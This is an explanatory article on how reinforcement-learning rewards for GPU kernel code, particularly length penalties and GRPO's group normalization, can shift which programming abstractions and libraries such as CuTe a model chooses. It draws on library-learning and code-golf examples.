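# Rewards for short code and the programming abstractions a model chooses

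## Training a model to write code, and the levels at which GPU code can be written

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it produces and making high-scoring output more likely. Developers use it to teach language models to program. The model writes a program, a computer compiles and runs it, and the result determines the score. Suppose the score is higher for fast programs and lower for long ones. One call to a library function can often replace twenty lines of code, so the model may start to use different libraries as a side effect, although nobody scored its choice of library. The clearest reported case is CUDA-L2, a system that writes matrix-multiplication code for graphics processors (GPUs). Su, Sun and colleagues (2025) wrote in *CUDA-L2* that the system tends to use a library called CuTe on large matrices because its reward favours short code, but they published no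 training run without that part of the reward. To judge their explanation, readers need to know how such training works and the levels at which people write GPU code.

### The training loop

One round of training starts with a prompt, such as a request for a function that multiplies two matrices of a given size. The model usually answers with several different programs, because it picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to a set of probabilities. Software then extracts the code from each answer, compiles it, runs it on test inputs and turns the outcome into a single number, the reward, without any human rating the answers. An update to the model's parameters makes programs like the well-rewarded ones more probable. In *MusaCoder* (2026), a system for the GPUs of the manufacturer Moore Threads, the whole training signal comes from the compiler and the checks. A later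 stage of training also gives the model the error report from a failed attempt and lets it try again.

The goal fits on one line, here in the notation of *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026):

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,[R(x,y)]$$

The problem x comes from a collection D, y is a program, and R(x, y) is its reward. The model π_θ, with parameters θ, assigns a probability to every program it could write for x. Training searches for the θ that maximizes the average reward J. The program enters this formula only through R, so two programs with equal rewards are equally good under it, whatever libraries they use. Training can also make any feature that tends to go with a higher R more common, whether or not the designers intended it.

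For GPU code the checks usually follow the pattern of Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench*, a set of 250 tasks, each with a reference solution in PyTorch, a widely used Python framework for neural networks. A generated program must compile and then match the reference on five sets of random inputs, to within a tolerance of 0.01. Its speed counts only if it passes both checks. The speed ratio is the reference's running time divided by the program's, so a value above 1 means the generated program is faster. The tolerance is needed because computers round numbers, and the order in which a GPU adds them changes the rounding. Su and colleagues avoided part of this problem by testing with matrices of zeros and ones. Every entry of the product is then a whole number, and the 16-bit format they used holds whole numbers exactly up to 2048, so a correct program has no rounding error below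 that limit.

The update step needs a baseline to compare rewards against, since a reward of 1.2 may be excellent on a hard problem but poor on an easy one. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, the critic, to predict the expected reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 and which CUDA-L2 uses, does not use a critic. Instead, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR* (2026) gives the full calculation. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, while a clipping rule limits how far a single update can go.

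If every answer in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards for that prompt, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes. GRPO also gives each answer one advantage for its whole length, so it cannot assign credit to parts of the answer, a limitation that *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) contrasts with PPO's critic. When a program beats its group's average, the line that imports a library therefore gets the same positive advantage as the loop that made the program fast.

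### What goes into the reward

The simplest reward for code is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. A program that passes nine tests out of ten gets the same 0 as one that does not compile, and on hard problems the model may go many rounds without a success to learn from. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed gives the model more feedback. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends keeping test results as the basis of the reward and adding similarity or step-by-step signals only where test results are too sparse.

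Rewarding correctness alone also doesn't favour the faster of two working programs, so *RLPF* (2026) rewards efficiency directly. This is especially important for GPU code, because speed is the main reason to write it. The reward in *AMDKernelVault* (2026), for programs on AMD's GPUs, combines compilation, correctness and speed. A program gets 0.4 for compiling and another 1.0 for matching the reference. If its speed ratio s is at least 1, it gets a further 0.375 × (log₂ s)², up to a cap of 1.5. A correct program that is as fast as the reference therefore gets 1.4, one that is twice as fast gets 1.775, and one that is four times as fast gets the maximum of 2.9. The credit for compiling provides some training signal while correct programs are rare, and the cap keeps an anomalous timing from dominating the reward. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel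 Generation* (2026) uses a similar scheme, but it penalises failure instead of giving partial credit, and its speed reward stops growing at sixteen times the speed of an ordinary sequential program.

Rounding makes numerical accuracy a matter of degree, and a faster program may be less accurate. Su and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of the largest output error from the reward. They also subtract a length penalty, an amount proportional to the length of the code, which they say is meant to push the model towards concise code. This penalty is the only term in their reward that depends directly on how the program is written, since speed and accuracy are properties of the program when it runs. All of these scores are proxy rewards, measurable quantities used during training in place of what the designers want.

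Training on rewards from execution improves GPU code. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) raised the share of correct programs from 56% to 82% and average speed relative to PyTorch from 0.53 to 1.10. The model in *CUDA Agent* (2026) often beat compilers that optimise such code automatically. On the single-operation tasks of the Stanford benchmark, its programs ran faster than PyTorch's default mode 99% of the time, according to the survey *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (Yu, Zang and colleagues, 2026).

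### What a GPU kernel does

A kernel is a program that runs on a GPU. Launching one starts many threads, often millions, which all execute the same code on different data. CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs, groups the threads into blocks and splits each block into warps, which are sets of 32 threads that execute each instruction together. NVIDIA's *Programming Model* describes the layers of memory: global memory, which every thread can reach; a small and much faster shared memory for the threads of one block; and registers, which hold a single thread's values.

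Matrix multiplication and attention take up most of the running time of language models, as Yu and colleagues point out, so engineers have worked hard on both. Each entry of a product C = AB comes from one row of A and one column of B: multiply them number by number and add up the results. A thread that computed one entry alone would fetch a whole row and a whole column from global memory, and its neighbours would fetch much of the same data again. Kernels avoid the waste by working on tiles, small rectangular pieces of the matrices:

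1. A block of threads copies one tile of A and one tile of B from global memory into shared memory, and from there into registers.
2. The tensor cores, hardware units for small matrix products, multiply the two tiles and add the result to a running total.
3. The block moves along the rows of A and down the columns of B and repeats the first two steps until it reaches the end.
4. The block writes the finished tile of C back to global memory.

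NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication* puts the gain from 16-by-16 tiles at about sixteenfold. Computing the 256 entries in a tile of C one at a time means fetching 256 rows and 256 columns, while computing the tile as a whole requires only 16 of each.

The idea is simple but complicated to implement. The code has to specify which thread copies which number, and where each number goes in shared memory so that threads don't wait to access the same spot. Fast kernels also start loading the next tiles while the tensor cores are still working on the current ones. Programming interfaces differ in how much of this detail they handle, which is called their abstraction level. The higher the level, the less the programmer has to write.

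### From assembly language to one line of Python

Adding two lists of numbers shows the difference on a small scale. In PyTorch it takes one line:

```python
c = a + b
```

In CUDA C++, the version of C++ that NVIDIA's compiler accepts for GPUs, the programmer writes what each thread does:

```cpp
__global__ void add(const float* x, const float* y, float* z, int n) {
    int i = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
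    if (i < n) z[i] = x[i] + y[i];
}
```

Each thread calculates its position in the list, checks that the position exists and adds one pair of numbers. This fragment leaves out the code that reserves memory, launches the kernel and connects it to PyTorch. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab published a model-written solution to the same task that includes all of this and is about forty lines long.

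PTX, the assembly language of NVIDIA's platform, is a lower level than CUDA C++. Its instructions are for an idealised processor, and another tool translates them into machine code for a particular GPU. NVIDIA's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* shows this same kind of addition at both levels. Eight lines of CUDA C++ become 35 lines of PTX containing 22 instructions, only one of which adds the two numbers from the lists. The rest fetch arguments, compute addresses and move data. Few people write PTX by hand. NVIDIA calls it a tool of last resort, though handwritten PTX gave a 7 to 14% speedup in one specialised kernel that combined a matrix product with a selection of the highest scores.

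A programmer who wants that control without leaving C++ can use intrinsics, which are functions that correspond to specific hardware instructions. Loops and variables are still ordinary C++, but the programmer has to arrange the data to suit the hardware. The tensor-core instructions covered in NVIDIA's *Warp-Level MMA Instructions Programming Guide* accept inputs only in a fixed layout. The kernel has to copy the tiles into shared memory, load pieces of them into registers, issue the multiplication and write the results back to global memory.

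WMMA, CUDA's basic C++ interface to the tensor cores, handles much of that. It has functions to load a piece of a matrix (a "fragment"), to multiply and accumulate, and to store the result. An NVIDIA example that multiplies two 16-by-16 matrices with one warp has eight statements in its body: three declare fragments, one sets the total to zero, two load the inputs, one multiplies and one stores the result. For larger matrices, the programmer still has to write the tiling around this code, including any overlap between loading and computing.

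CUTLASS is NVIDIA's C++ library of building blocks for matrix multiplication. It includes CuTe, a template library for describing data layouts and tiled operations. The programmer specifies the shape of the data and how to divide it among threads, and CuTe works out the indexing, which NVIDIA's *CUTLASS 4.7.0* (2026) calls "mechanical bookkeeping". In NVIDIA's *CuTe dense matrix-matrix multiply tutorial*, the main loop of a kernel consists essentially of calls to two functions, one that copies tiles and one that multiplies them. CuTe also has a Python version built on the same concepts. According to NVIDIA's *Achieve CUTLASS C++ Performance with Python APIs Using CuTe DSL*, it produces kernels of similar speed and compiles matrix multiplication about a hundred times faster than the C++ templates do.

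Triton, a Python-based language from OpenAI, is one level higher. The programmer writes operations on whole tiles, and a compiler assigns the work to threads and generates PTX. NVIDIA has since added its own tile language, CUDA Tile, first for Python and, from version 13.3 of its toolkit, for C++ (*Writing Tile Kernels*). A complete matrix-multiplication kernel that NVIDIA wrote in the Python version has a body of eight statements, which follow the four steps of tiling almost word for word and don't refer to threads or shared memory. At the highest level, the user writes no kernel and just calls PyTorch's `torch.matmul(a, b)`, which hands 16-bit matrices to cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed-source library of ready-made kernels.

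These levels do not form a strict order. Su and colleagues contrast "raw" WMMA and "raw" CUDA intrinsics with CuTe, but WMMA is itself an interface over lower-level instructions. It even hides how data is arranged across threads, which CuTe is designed to let the programmer control. NVIDIA does not specify which thread holds which element of a WMMA fragment, and warns developers not to rely on any particular arrangement. CuTe is built on thin wrappers around PTX instructions, so a kernel written with it can use the same hardware operations as one written with intrinsics.

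A model in training can use only the levels its designers allow. The Stanford benchmark accepts solutions at any level. CUDA-L2's kernels had to be source files for NVIDIA's CUDA compiler, so it could use inline PTX, intrinsics, WMMA, CuTe and CUTLASS, but not Triton or any other language embedded in Python.

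## What counts as short, and when an abstraction makes a program shorter

A length penalty like the one in CUDA-L2 needs a unit of length, and the choice of unit can change which of two programs is shorter. The code below adds up `x`, a Python list of four numbers, in three ways:

```python
# written out
s=x[0]+x[1]+x[2]+x[3]

# loop
s=0
for i in range(4):s+=x[i]

# library call
s=sum(x)
```

The counts in the table exclude comments. Python tokens are the names, numbers, operators, brackets and other symbols that Python's parser reads. The last column counts one node for each name, number and operation in the syntax tree, the structure the parser builds from those tokens.

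| Version | Characters | Lines | Python tokens | Syntax-tree nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written out | 21 | 1 | 21 | 17 |
| Loop | 29 | 2 | 17 | 13 |
| Library call | 8 | 1 | 6 | 5 |

The library call is the shortest or tied for shortest in every column. A penalty per character favors the written-out sum over the loop, while a penalty per token favors the loop.

### Seven measures of length

If the unit is the character, a programmer can save length by shortening names, deleting spaces and dropping comments. People do this for sport in code golf, where the shortest working program wins however hard it is to read. Mao (2025), in *Golfing ARC-AGI with a Evolutionary Agentic Loop*, describes a contest with 400 puzzles about small coloured grids. One of them asks for a 9-by-9 grid made of nine blocks, with a copy of the 3-by-3 input wherever the input has a coloured cell and a black block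 everywhere else. Mao's team got its solution down to 61 characters. With its variables renamed, it reads:

```python
p=lambda g:[[x&y for x in r for y in s]for r in g for s in g]
```

The best public solution, again with other variable names, has 58:

```python
p=lambda*a:[[*a,min,p][2](x,y)for x in a[0]for y in a[-1]]
```

This function calls itself on every pair of rows. The expression `[*a,min,p][2]` selects `p` when the function is called with one argument and `min` when it is called with two, so one expression covers both cases. In Python tokens, though, the 58-character program is longer than the other program, with 39 tokens against 28.

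Lines are a cruder unit. Long names and end-of-line comments don't raise the count, and packing more code into each line lowers it. Both golfed programs count as one line, so they rank as shorter than the two-line loop above, even though the loop has half as many characters.

Model tokens, the units a language model writes in, are a convenient measure because training software already counts them. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, usually keeps common words whole and breaks up rare strings, so the name `count` probably uses fewer tokens than `xq7`, although it has more characters. The number of tokens also depends on the model. *The Hidden Cost of Readability* (2025) found that line breaks made up an average of 17.5% of the tokens in code given to Gemini 1.5, but only 7.5% for GPT-4o. Removing line breaks, spaces or indentation from that input shortened the models' output by only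 0.4 to 3.8% on average.

Language tokens, like the Python tokens in the table, are defined by the rules of the programming language, so they are the same for every model. A name counts as one token whether it is `n` or `number_of_remaining_rows`, and comments don't count. The main ways to lower the count are therefore to write a program that does less or to call functions that do more of the work.

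Counting syntax-tree nodes goes a step further and leaves out brackets and punctuation. The expression `(a+b)*(c+d)` has 11 tokens and 7 nodes, while `a*b+c*d+e` has 9 of each, so the first is shorter in nodes but longer in tokens.

Counting instructions in the compiled program removes the effect of names, comments and layout. It can also remove the advantage of calling a library. With C++ templates, the compiler generates the library's code inside the program, so a one-line library call may become hundreds of instructions and count as longer than ten lines of handwritten arithmetic.

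Minimum description length (MDL) counts the bits needed to encode a program under a reference model that gives every program a probability. A program ρ with probability p(ρ) takes −log₂ p(ρ) bits. If the reference model produces the program one symbol at a time, the probabilities multiply and the costs add up:

$$-\log_2 p(\rho)=\sum_i -\log_2 p(s_i\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

Every probability is below 1, so each extra symbol adds bits to the total. Wong, Ellis and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics*, can therefore treat a preference for probable programs as a preference for short ones. If all symbols were equally likely, MDL would just be the token count times a constant. In practice the number of bits per symbol varies a lot. Ten symbols with probability 1/2 take 10 bits, while three symbols with probability 1/64 take 18. Conventional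 code takes fewer bits than golfed code under this measure. When a language model supplies the probabilities, calls to popular libraries should also take few bits, since they are common in its training data.

### The break-even point

Suppose a piece of code of length b occurs n times in a program. A programmer can move it into a function and replace each occurrence with a call of length c. The program then contains the body once, plus some overhead d for the function's name, parameters and other syntax. Its length for this part of the work goes from nb to nc + b + d, so the new function makes the program shorter if

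$$n(b-c) > b+d$$

With b = 30, c = 5 and d = 8, a function used once raises the length from 30 to 43. Using it twice reduces the length from 60 to 48, so the function makes the program shorter from the second use onward. A new function used only once always makes the program longer, because the program still contains the whole body and now has a call and a definition as well.

Golfers face this trade-off even with a single word. One of Mao's programs defines `R=range;` so that it can write `R` instead of `range`. The definition takes eight characters and each use saves four, so the abbreviation shortens the program only if it is used at least three times. That program uses it three times and saves four characters. Another program on the same page defines the abbreviation in its parameter list, which takes nine characters, and uses it only twice, so the program is one character longer than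 it would be without the abbreviation.

If the function already exists in a library whose code does not count, the body and the overhead drop out and the condition becomes b > c. Any call shorter than the code it replaces then shortens the program from the first use. With a body of 10 and the same c and d as before, a library function saves 5 per use, whereas a new function needs four uses to offset the length its definition adds. A penalty on the length of the submitted file alone therefore favours library abstractions over new ones.

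Borrowing an abstraction may still add a fixed length to the program, which has to import the library. If the import has length m, borrowing makes the program shorter only when n(b − c) > m. The import can be decisive in code golf. Mao shows a 168-character solution that starts by importing `Counter`, a counting tool from Python's standard library. The import line takes 31 characters, and a 111-character solution does without it. In a GPU kernel, one `#include` line is short compared with the indexing code that CuTe saves.

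Training rewards each generated program separately, which adds to the advantage of existing libraries because n counts only the uses within that program. A function that would be useful in a hundred programs has to save enough code in each one to make up for the length of its definition. Stengel-Eskin, Prasad and Bansal (2024) write in *REGAL* that language models that write programs one at a time often repeat the same functionality because they lack the overall view needed to develop useful abstractions, and that a one-off script is reasonable for a single isolated task.

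### Library learning: abstraction as compression

Research on library learning takes that overall view. A system looks for functions that would shorten a whole collection of programs, and it counts the definitions too. The approach became well known through DreamCoder, which Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, built to solve programming problems from a few examples. *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026) gives its objective as:

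$$\text{MDL}=L(\text{library})+\sum_i L(\text{program}_i\mid\text{library})$$

L is description length, so a good abstraction by this definition is one that compresses the programs. In each cycle, DreamCoder first searches for programs that solve its tasks with the functions it has. It then rewrites those programs in many equivalent ways, looks for fragments they share, and adds a fragment to the library if doing so lowers the total description length. Finally, it trains a neural network to guide the next search.

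In one experiment DreamCoder built a library of about 20 list operations, including a function that returns the nth largest number in a list. With that library it took under ten minutes to find a program that sorts a list in five function calls. The same program takes 32 calls when written with DreamCoder's starting functions, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding that version by brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years.

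A bigger library also makes each call take more bits, because the call has to pick from more functions. With 16 equally likely functions a call takes 4 bits, and with 32 it takes 5. Going from 16 to 32 therefore makes the total code shorter only if programs need over a fifth fewer calls and the bits saved exceed the bits needed for the new definitions.

*Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) defines the value of an abstraction as the reduction in the programs' total size minus the size of the abstraction itself, both measured on the syntax tree. In the paper's example, three short arithmetic programs each add 3 to a product. Suppose each built-in symbol counts as 1, while variables and brackets count as 0. A function for "3 plus α times β" then has size 3 and shortens each program by 2, for a net reduction of 3. With only one program, the total would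 grow by 1. The paper's tool, Stitch, found libraries about as good as those found by DreamCoder's method, and ran 1,000 to 10,000 times faster.

Compression can favour a specific function over a more general one. Wong and colleagues give the example of a set of drawings that includes a large hexagon with sides of length 3. Most programmers would write a function that takes the number of sides and their length. A compressing system may choose one that fixes the length at 3, since a second parameter would lengthen every call. Similarly, if an argument has the same value everywhere in the programs, Stitch moves that value into the function body. The library that best compresses the current programs can therefore be too specific for later ones.

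Some evidence suggests that compression finds abstractions people would recognise. Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022), in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, asked people to describe 500 patterns on a 4-by-4 grid and had DreamCoder write programs to draw them. Patterns with short human descriptions tended to have short programs when DreamCoder could build a library, but the correlation was not significant when it couldn't.

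DreamCoder writes its programs in a small mathematical language that few software developers use. REGAL applies the idea to Python and replaces the symbolic search with a language model. GPT-3.5 rewrites batches of similar programs around shared helper functions, and the system runs the rewritten programs to check that they still work. It edits helpers that fail and deletes those it cannot repair. REGAL therefore selects functions by whether the programs that use them succeed and does not measure length. The helpers raised CodeLlama-13B's accuracy from 45.6% to 57.1% on drawing tasks and from 42.8% to 68.9% on date questions, but the larger Lemur-70B did slightly worse with them on two sets of mathematics problems.

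### A test of description length on ordinary code

In *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025) considered how to measure length when a model reorganises ordinary Python code. They rejected total token count as an objective because the shortest program may be unnatural and hard to extend. Their example is Perl golf, a game of writing the shortest possible Perl program, which produces notoriously unreadable code. They chose MDL instead, with a language model as the reference. Like DreamCoder's objective, theirs adds the bits for the library to the bits for each rewritten program given the library.

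If any rewritten program passes fewer tests than the original, the total counts as infinite, which rules that version out. The second term measures a program's length under a model that has just read the library, so a call to a clearly named function in that library should add little to it.

The Librarian system works on groups of three related programs. For each group, OpenAI's o4-mini proposes eight ways of rewriting the programs around shared functions. Librarian discards proposals that fail more tests than the originals, scores the rest with a different model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and keeps the one with the lowest MDL. It adds the functions from that proposal to the library, where rewrites of later groups can use them.

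Kovačič and colleagues tested Librarian on ten collections of 30 solutions to programming-contest problems. The rewritten code, including the library, took 53% as many bits as the original (an MDL ratio of 0.53) and 66% as many tokens. The average token therefore took about a fifth fewer bits, meaning it was more predictable. The rewritten programs passed 90.67% of their tests, 6.33 percentage points more than before. The libraries had about ten functions each, with an average of five calls per function, but 38% of the functions were used only once. According to the break-even formula, a function used only once makes the code longer. Such functions can remain because Librarian compares whole proposals and doesn't test each function separately.

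The researchers also ran Librarian on six collections with two other objectives, the number of tokens and cyclomatic complexity, which counts the paths through a program's control flow. Minimising MDL also reduced the other two, but minimising either of those did not reduce MDL.

They then asked four judges to choose between two rewritten versions of the same code, for 19 cases. MDL agreed best with the judges' choices, and token count was a reasonable second. This is weak evidence for MDL. The judges were study authors, although they didn't know the scores. The pairs included the versions with the highest and lowest perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model), which may have given MDL an advantage. The instructions also told the judges to look for reusable functions and not to prefer a version because its main programs were short.

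Kovačič and colleagues also added their MDL selection method to REGAL and tested the resulting libraries on new problems. With GPT-3.5, accuracy rose from 49.3% to 69.9% on drawing tasks and from 90.2% to 94.7% on date questions. The modified system also chose among five proposed libraries, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

The study also found that these measures can diverge widely. Two coding agents, one planning and one writing the code, reorganised a small collection called `config_schema`. The reorganised code still passed every test and had fewer logical lines (626, down from 949) and lower cyclomatic complexity, but its MDL more than doubled.

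MDL can also fall when little has changed. OpenAI's codex-mini reorganised eight of the contest collections without changing the pass rate or cyclomatic complexity of any of them. Each collection's token count rose by 230 to 234, or about eight tokens per program, which looks like one import line added to each file and almost no reorganisation. Yet MDL fell by 13% on average. Part of a low MDL ratio may therefore reflect how the scoring works rather than any new abstraction. Kovačič and colleagues warn that compression may not go together with reuse.

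### Short programs that are not more abstract

Shorter code is not always more abstract, as golfed programs show most clearly, so a length penalty alone may not produce high-level code. The organisers of Mao's contest had hoped for better. According to NeurIPS's *The 2025 Google Code Golf Championship* (2025), a set of concise programs "emphasizing robustness and simplicity" could serve as reference solutions for the puzzles.

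In one puzzle, the program must colour yellow every black area that a green border encloses. Mao's first solution has 320 characters and uses a standard method, which marks every black cell that can be reached from the edges of the grid and colours the rest yellow. His team's best solution has 104 characters on one line. It colours all the black cells yellow, turns a yellow cell black again if its left neighbour is black, rotates the grid by 90 degrees and repeats, for 96 passes in all. It is shorter mainly because it uses a different algorithm that takes fewer characters to write, and the reader has to work out why that algorithm works.

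Shibata (2025), in *NeurIPS 2025*, explains how a team of contestants compressed its source code with zlib, a standard compression library, and submitted the compressed data with a short instruction to unpack and run it. The submitted file is shorter and calls a library, but the program it unpacks is at the same level of abstraction as before.

Using a loop can change a program's length without changing its abstraction level. In the example at the start of this section, both the loop and the written-out sum handle every index explicitly. The loop adds a fixed amount of code, as a function definition does, so it is shorter only when there are enough repetitions. It takes six numbers for the loop to be shorter in characters and four for it to be shorter in Python tokens.

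A wrapper, a function that only encloses a piece of code under a name, can make a program more abstract but also longer. If it is used only once, it always adds to the total code. It still shortens the main program, so whether it counts as a saving depends on whether its own code is included. In one example from Kovačič and colleagues, a model moved nearly all of a contest solution into a function called `build_max_beauty_perm`, leaving the main program only to read a number, call the function and print the answer. No other problem is likely to need that function, but a length penalty that ignored helper files would still reward the move every time.

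Single-use functions are common in libraries that language models write. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, examined two systems that build libraries for mathematics, LEGO-Prover and TroVE. LEGO-Prover had learned over 20,000 lemmas, but in the records of its successful proofs only one lemma appeared word for word in two solutions. TroVE ended up with 15 functions and reused them successfully three times in 3,201 questions. When the researchers prevented TroVE from reusing functions and gave it the same number of attempts, its accuracy rose on three of the four problem sets. They suspect that the problems were too diverse and that Python's standard libraries already covered what the problems had in common. That fits the break-even formula, under which new functions save little code where good ones already exist. Their later study, *LLM Library Learning Fails*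 (2025), again found no evidence that LEGO-Prover directly reuses its lemmas.

A short call can also run a slow routine. The 168-character program that imports `Counter` counts the cells of every colour in a single pass over the grid. The 111-character version calls the list method `count`, which goes through the whole list once for every colour and again for every cell of the output. The wasted time is negligible on a small grid but grows quickly with the size of the input. None of the seven measures reflects the difference, because the repeated work happens while the program runs.

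## How a length term changes which program is reinforced

A length penalty sets an exchange rate between speed and length. Suppose the reward R for a correct GPU kernel is its speed ratio s minus a penalty for its length L, counted here in lines:

$$R=s-\beta L$$

The penalty coefficient β is the reward lost per line. A kernel that is ΔL lines longer than another gets a higher reward only if its speed ratio is higher by more than βΔL.

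### The exchange rate in an invented example

In a made-up example, two correct kernels perform the same matrix multiplication. The first uses raw CUDA, has a speed ratio of 1.10 and takes 400 lines. The second uses a library, has a speed ratio of 1.08 and takes 150 lines. Without a length penalty, the raw kernel scores higher. With a penalty of β = 0.0001 per line, the raw kernel loses 0.040 and the library kernel loses 0.015, so the library kernel scores higher, at 1.065 to 1.060. The order flips at β = 0.02/250 = 0.00008, where the penalty for the raw kernel's extra 250 lines equals its 0.02 advantage in speed ratio.

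Any other 150-line kernel with the same speed would also score 1.065, including one that packs more raw code into each line. The penalty therefore pushes a model towards libraries only if they make it easy to write shorter kernels that are nearly as fast.

The same β can also change which kernel scores higher on one problem but not on another. If the raw kernel had a speed ratio of 1.30, β would have to exceed 0.00088 for the library kernel to score higher. A length penalty has the most influence when the competing kernels are close in speed or the reward gives them similar credit for speed. In AMDKernelVault's reward, for example, the speed bonus stops growing once a program is four times as fast as its reference. If that reward included a length penalty, the shorter of two correct kernels above the cap would score higher at any positive β.

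Pass rates also matter, because training makes a library more common if the programs that use it get a higher average reward, and that average includes programs that fail. Suppose failing programs get no credit for speed but are still penalized for length. If 60% of the library kernels and 50% of the raw ones pass the tests, the average reward at β = 0.0001 is 0.633 for the library kernels and 0.510 for the raw ones. The length penalty accounts for 0.025 of the 0.123 gap, and most of the rest comes from the pass rates. With the pass rates swapped, the raw kernels are ahead by 0.095 despite the penalty. A model trained with a length penalty can therefore start using a library more mainly because the library helps it avoid errors.

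### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation when it computes advantages, which can cancel β. For example, four hypothetical kernels could be equally fast and correct but differ in length, with a mean of 250 lines and a standard deviation of about 93.5 lines.

| Lines | Reward minus average, β = 0.0001 | Reward minus average, β = 0.00001 | Advantage at either β |
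|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | +0.010 | +0.0010 | +1.07 |
| 200 | +0.005 | +0.0005 | +0.53 |
| 250 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 400 | −0.015 | −0.0015 | −1.60 |

Making β ten times smaller makes the differences between rewards ten times smaller, but it does the same to their standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{-\beta\,(L_i-\bar L)}{\beta\,\sigma_L}=-\frac{L_i-\bar L}{\sigma_L}$$

Here A_i is the advantage of kernel i, L̄ is the average length and σ_L is the standard deviation of the lengths. Even a tiny β, chosen so that length will hardly matter, produces full-sized advantages whenever the kernels in a group differ only in length.

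*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, the division removes the size of the gap between the rewards and preserves only which one is higher. If the raw kernel and the library kernel from the first example formed a group, the raw kernel would get +1 at β = 0.00007 and −1 at β = 0.00009.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, demonstrated the cancellation in training, using a small prediction reward instead of a length term. Wang trained language-model agents on simulated household tasks worth 10 points for success and nothing for failure, and added a small reward tied to how well the agents predicted what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, the rewards differed only in this small term. With coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the largest advantages were about 7 to 9 in size, with no trend,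 and the success rate ended at 1% or lower in all three runs. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought performance back to the level of comparable runs without the prediction reward.

A length penalty could have a similar effect in groups where every program fails, if it also applies to failing programs. Such groups can be common. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied rewards for fast Python programs. Early in one run, 40 to 50% of their groups had the same reward for every answer, most often because all the answers had failed. Those groups normally have no effect on the model. With a length penalty on failing programs and GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, they would train it at full strength to write shorter failing programs.

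The cancellation is exact only when nothing else varies, and measured running times always vary slightly. Suppose timing noise unrelated to length gives the four kernels' speed ratios a standard deviation of 0.01. At β = 0.0001, the differences in length contribute a standard deviation of about 0.009, and the part of the 400-line kernel's advantage that comes from length shrinks from −1.60 to about −1.10. At β = 0.00001, it shrinks to about −0.15. So the size of β matters again once the noise exceeds the differences due to length. But noise tends to average out over many groups, while the length penalty favors shorter kernels in every group, so even a small effect can accumulate.

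Timing noise can be very large. Outside any training run, Chambon and colleagues repeatedly timed unchanged programs and ranked them against human solutions. In a local sandbox, which would share machines with the model during training, a program's best and worst rankings were 41 percentile points apart on average. On a separate service that isolated each program, rankings varied by about 3 points. These were Python programs on ordinary processors, so the figures may not apply to GPU kernels.

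For this reason, Chambon and colleagues subtract the group's average but don't divide by its standard deviation. Dividing would turn a single timing fluctuation in an otherwise uniform group into a large advantage. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) argues more generally that the division does harm when rewards are close together and noisy, and has little effect when they are sparse and free of noise. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, object that the division gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never gets right.

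There are also reasons to keep the division. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) shows that it works like an adaptive step size, which adjusts how far each update moves the model. When a reward has several terms, dropping the division can also keep the model from learning one of them at all. In *GDPO* (2026), researchers trained a small model to call software tools and rewarded it for both correct calls and correct formatting. Without the division, accuracy was about the same (29%, against 30% with it), but the share of correctly formatted answers fell from 76% to zero. A length penalty is also a second term, so dropping the division to keep β meaningful carries the same risk.

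### A length preference without a penalty

GRPO can affect length even when the reward ignores it. Its original loss averages over the tokens of each answer before averaging over answers:

$$\frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{S_1}{|o_1|}+\frac{S_2}{|o_2|}+\dots+\frac{S_G}{|o_G|}\right)$$

G is the number of answers in the group and |o_i| is the number of tokens in answer i. S_i is a sum with one term for each of those tokens, and each term depends on the answer's advantage. Because of the factor 1/|o_i|, each token in a 1,000-token answer has a tenth of the weight of a token in a 100-token answer with the same advantage. Liu and colleagues note that training therefore reinforces the tokens of short answers more strongly when the advantage is positive, which favours brevity. They also note that it discourages the tokens of long answers less when the advantage is negative, so wrong answers tend to get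 longer.

Liu and colleagues tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on mathematics questions with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. They then removed both the factor 1/|o_i| and the division by the standard deviation, and called the result Dr. GRPO. With Dr. GRPO, answers no longer kept getting longer in this way, and wrong answers on the test problems were much shorter. Because they made both changes at once, the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from removing the length factor alone. They also found the length factor in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's published formula does not contain it.

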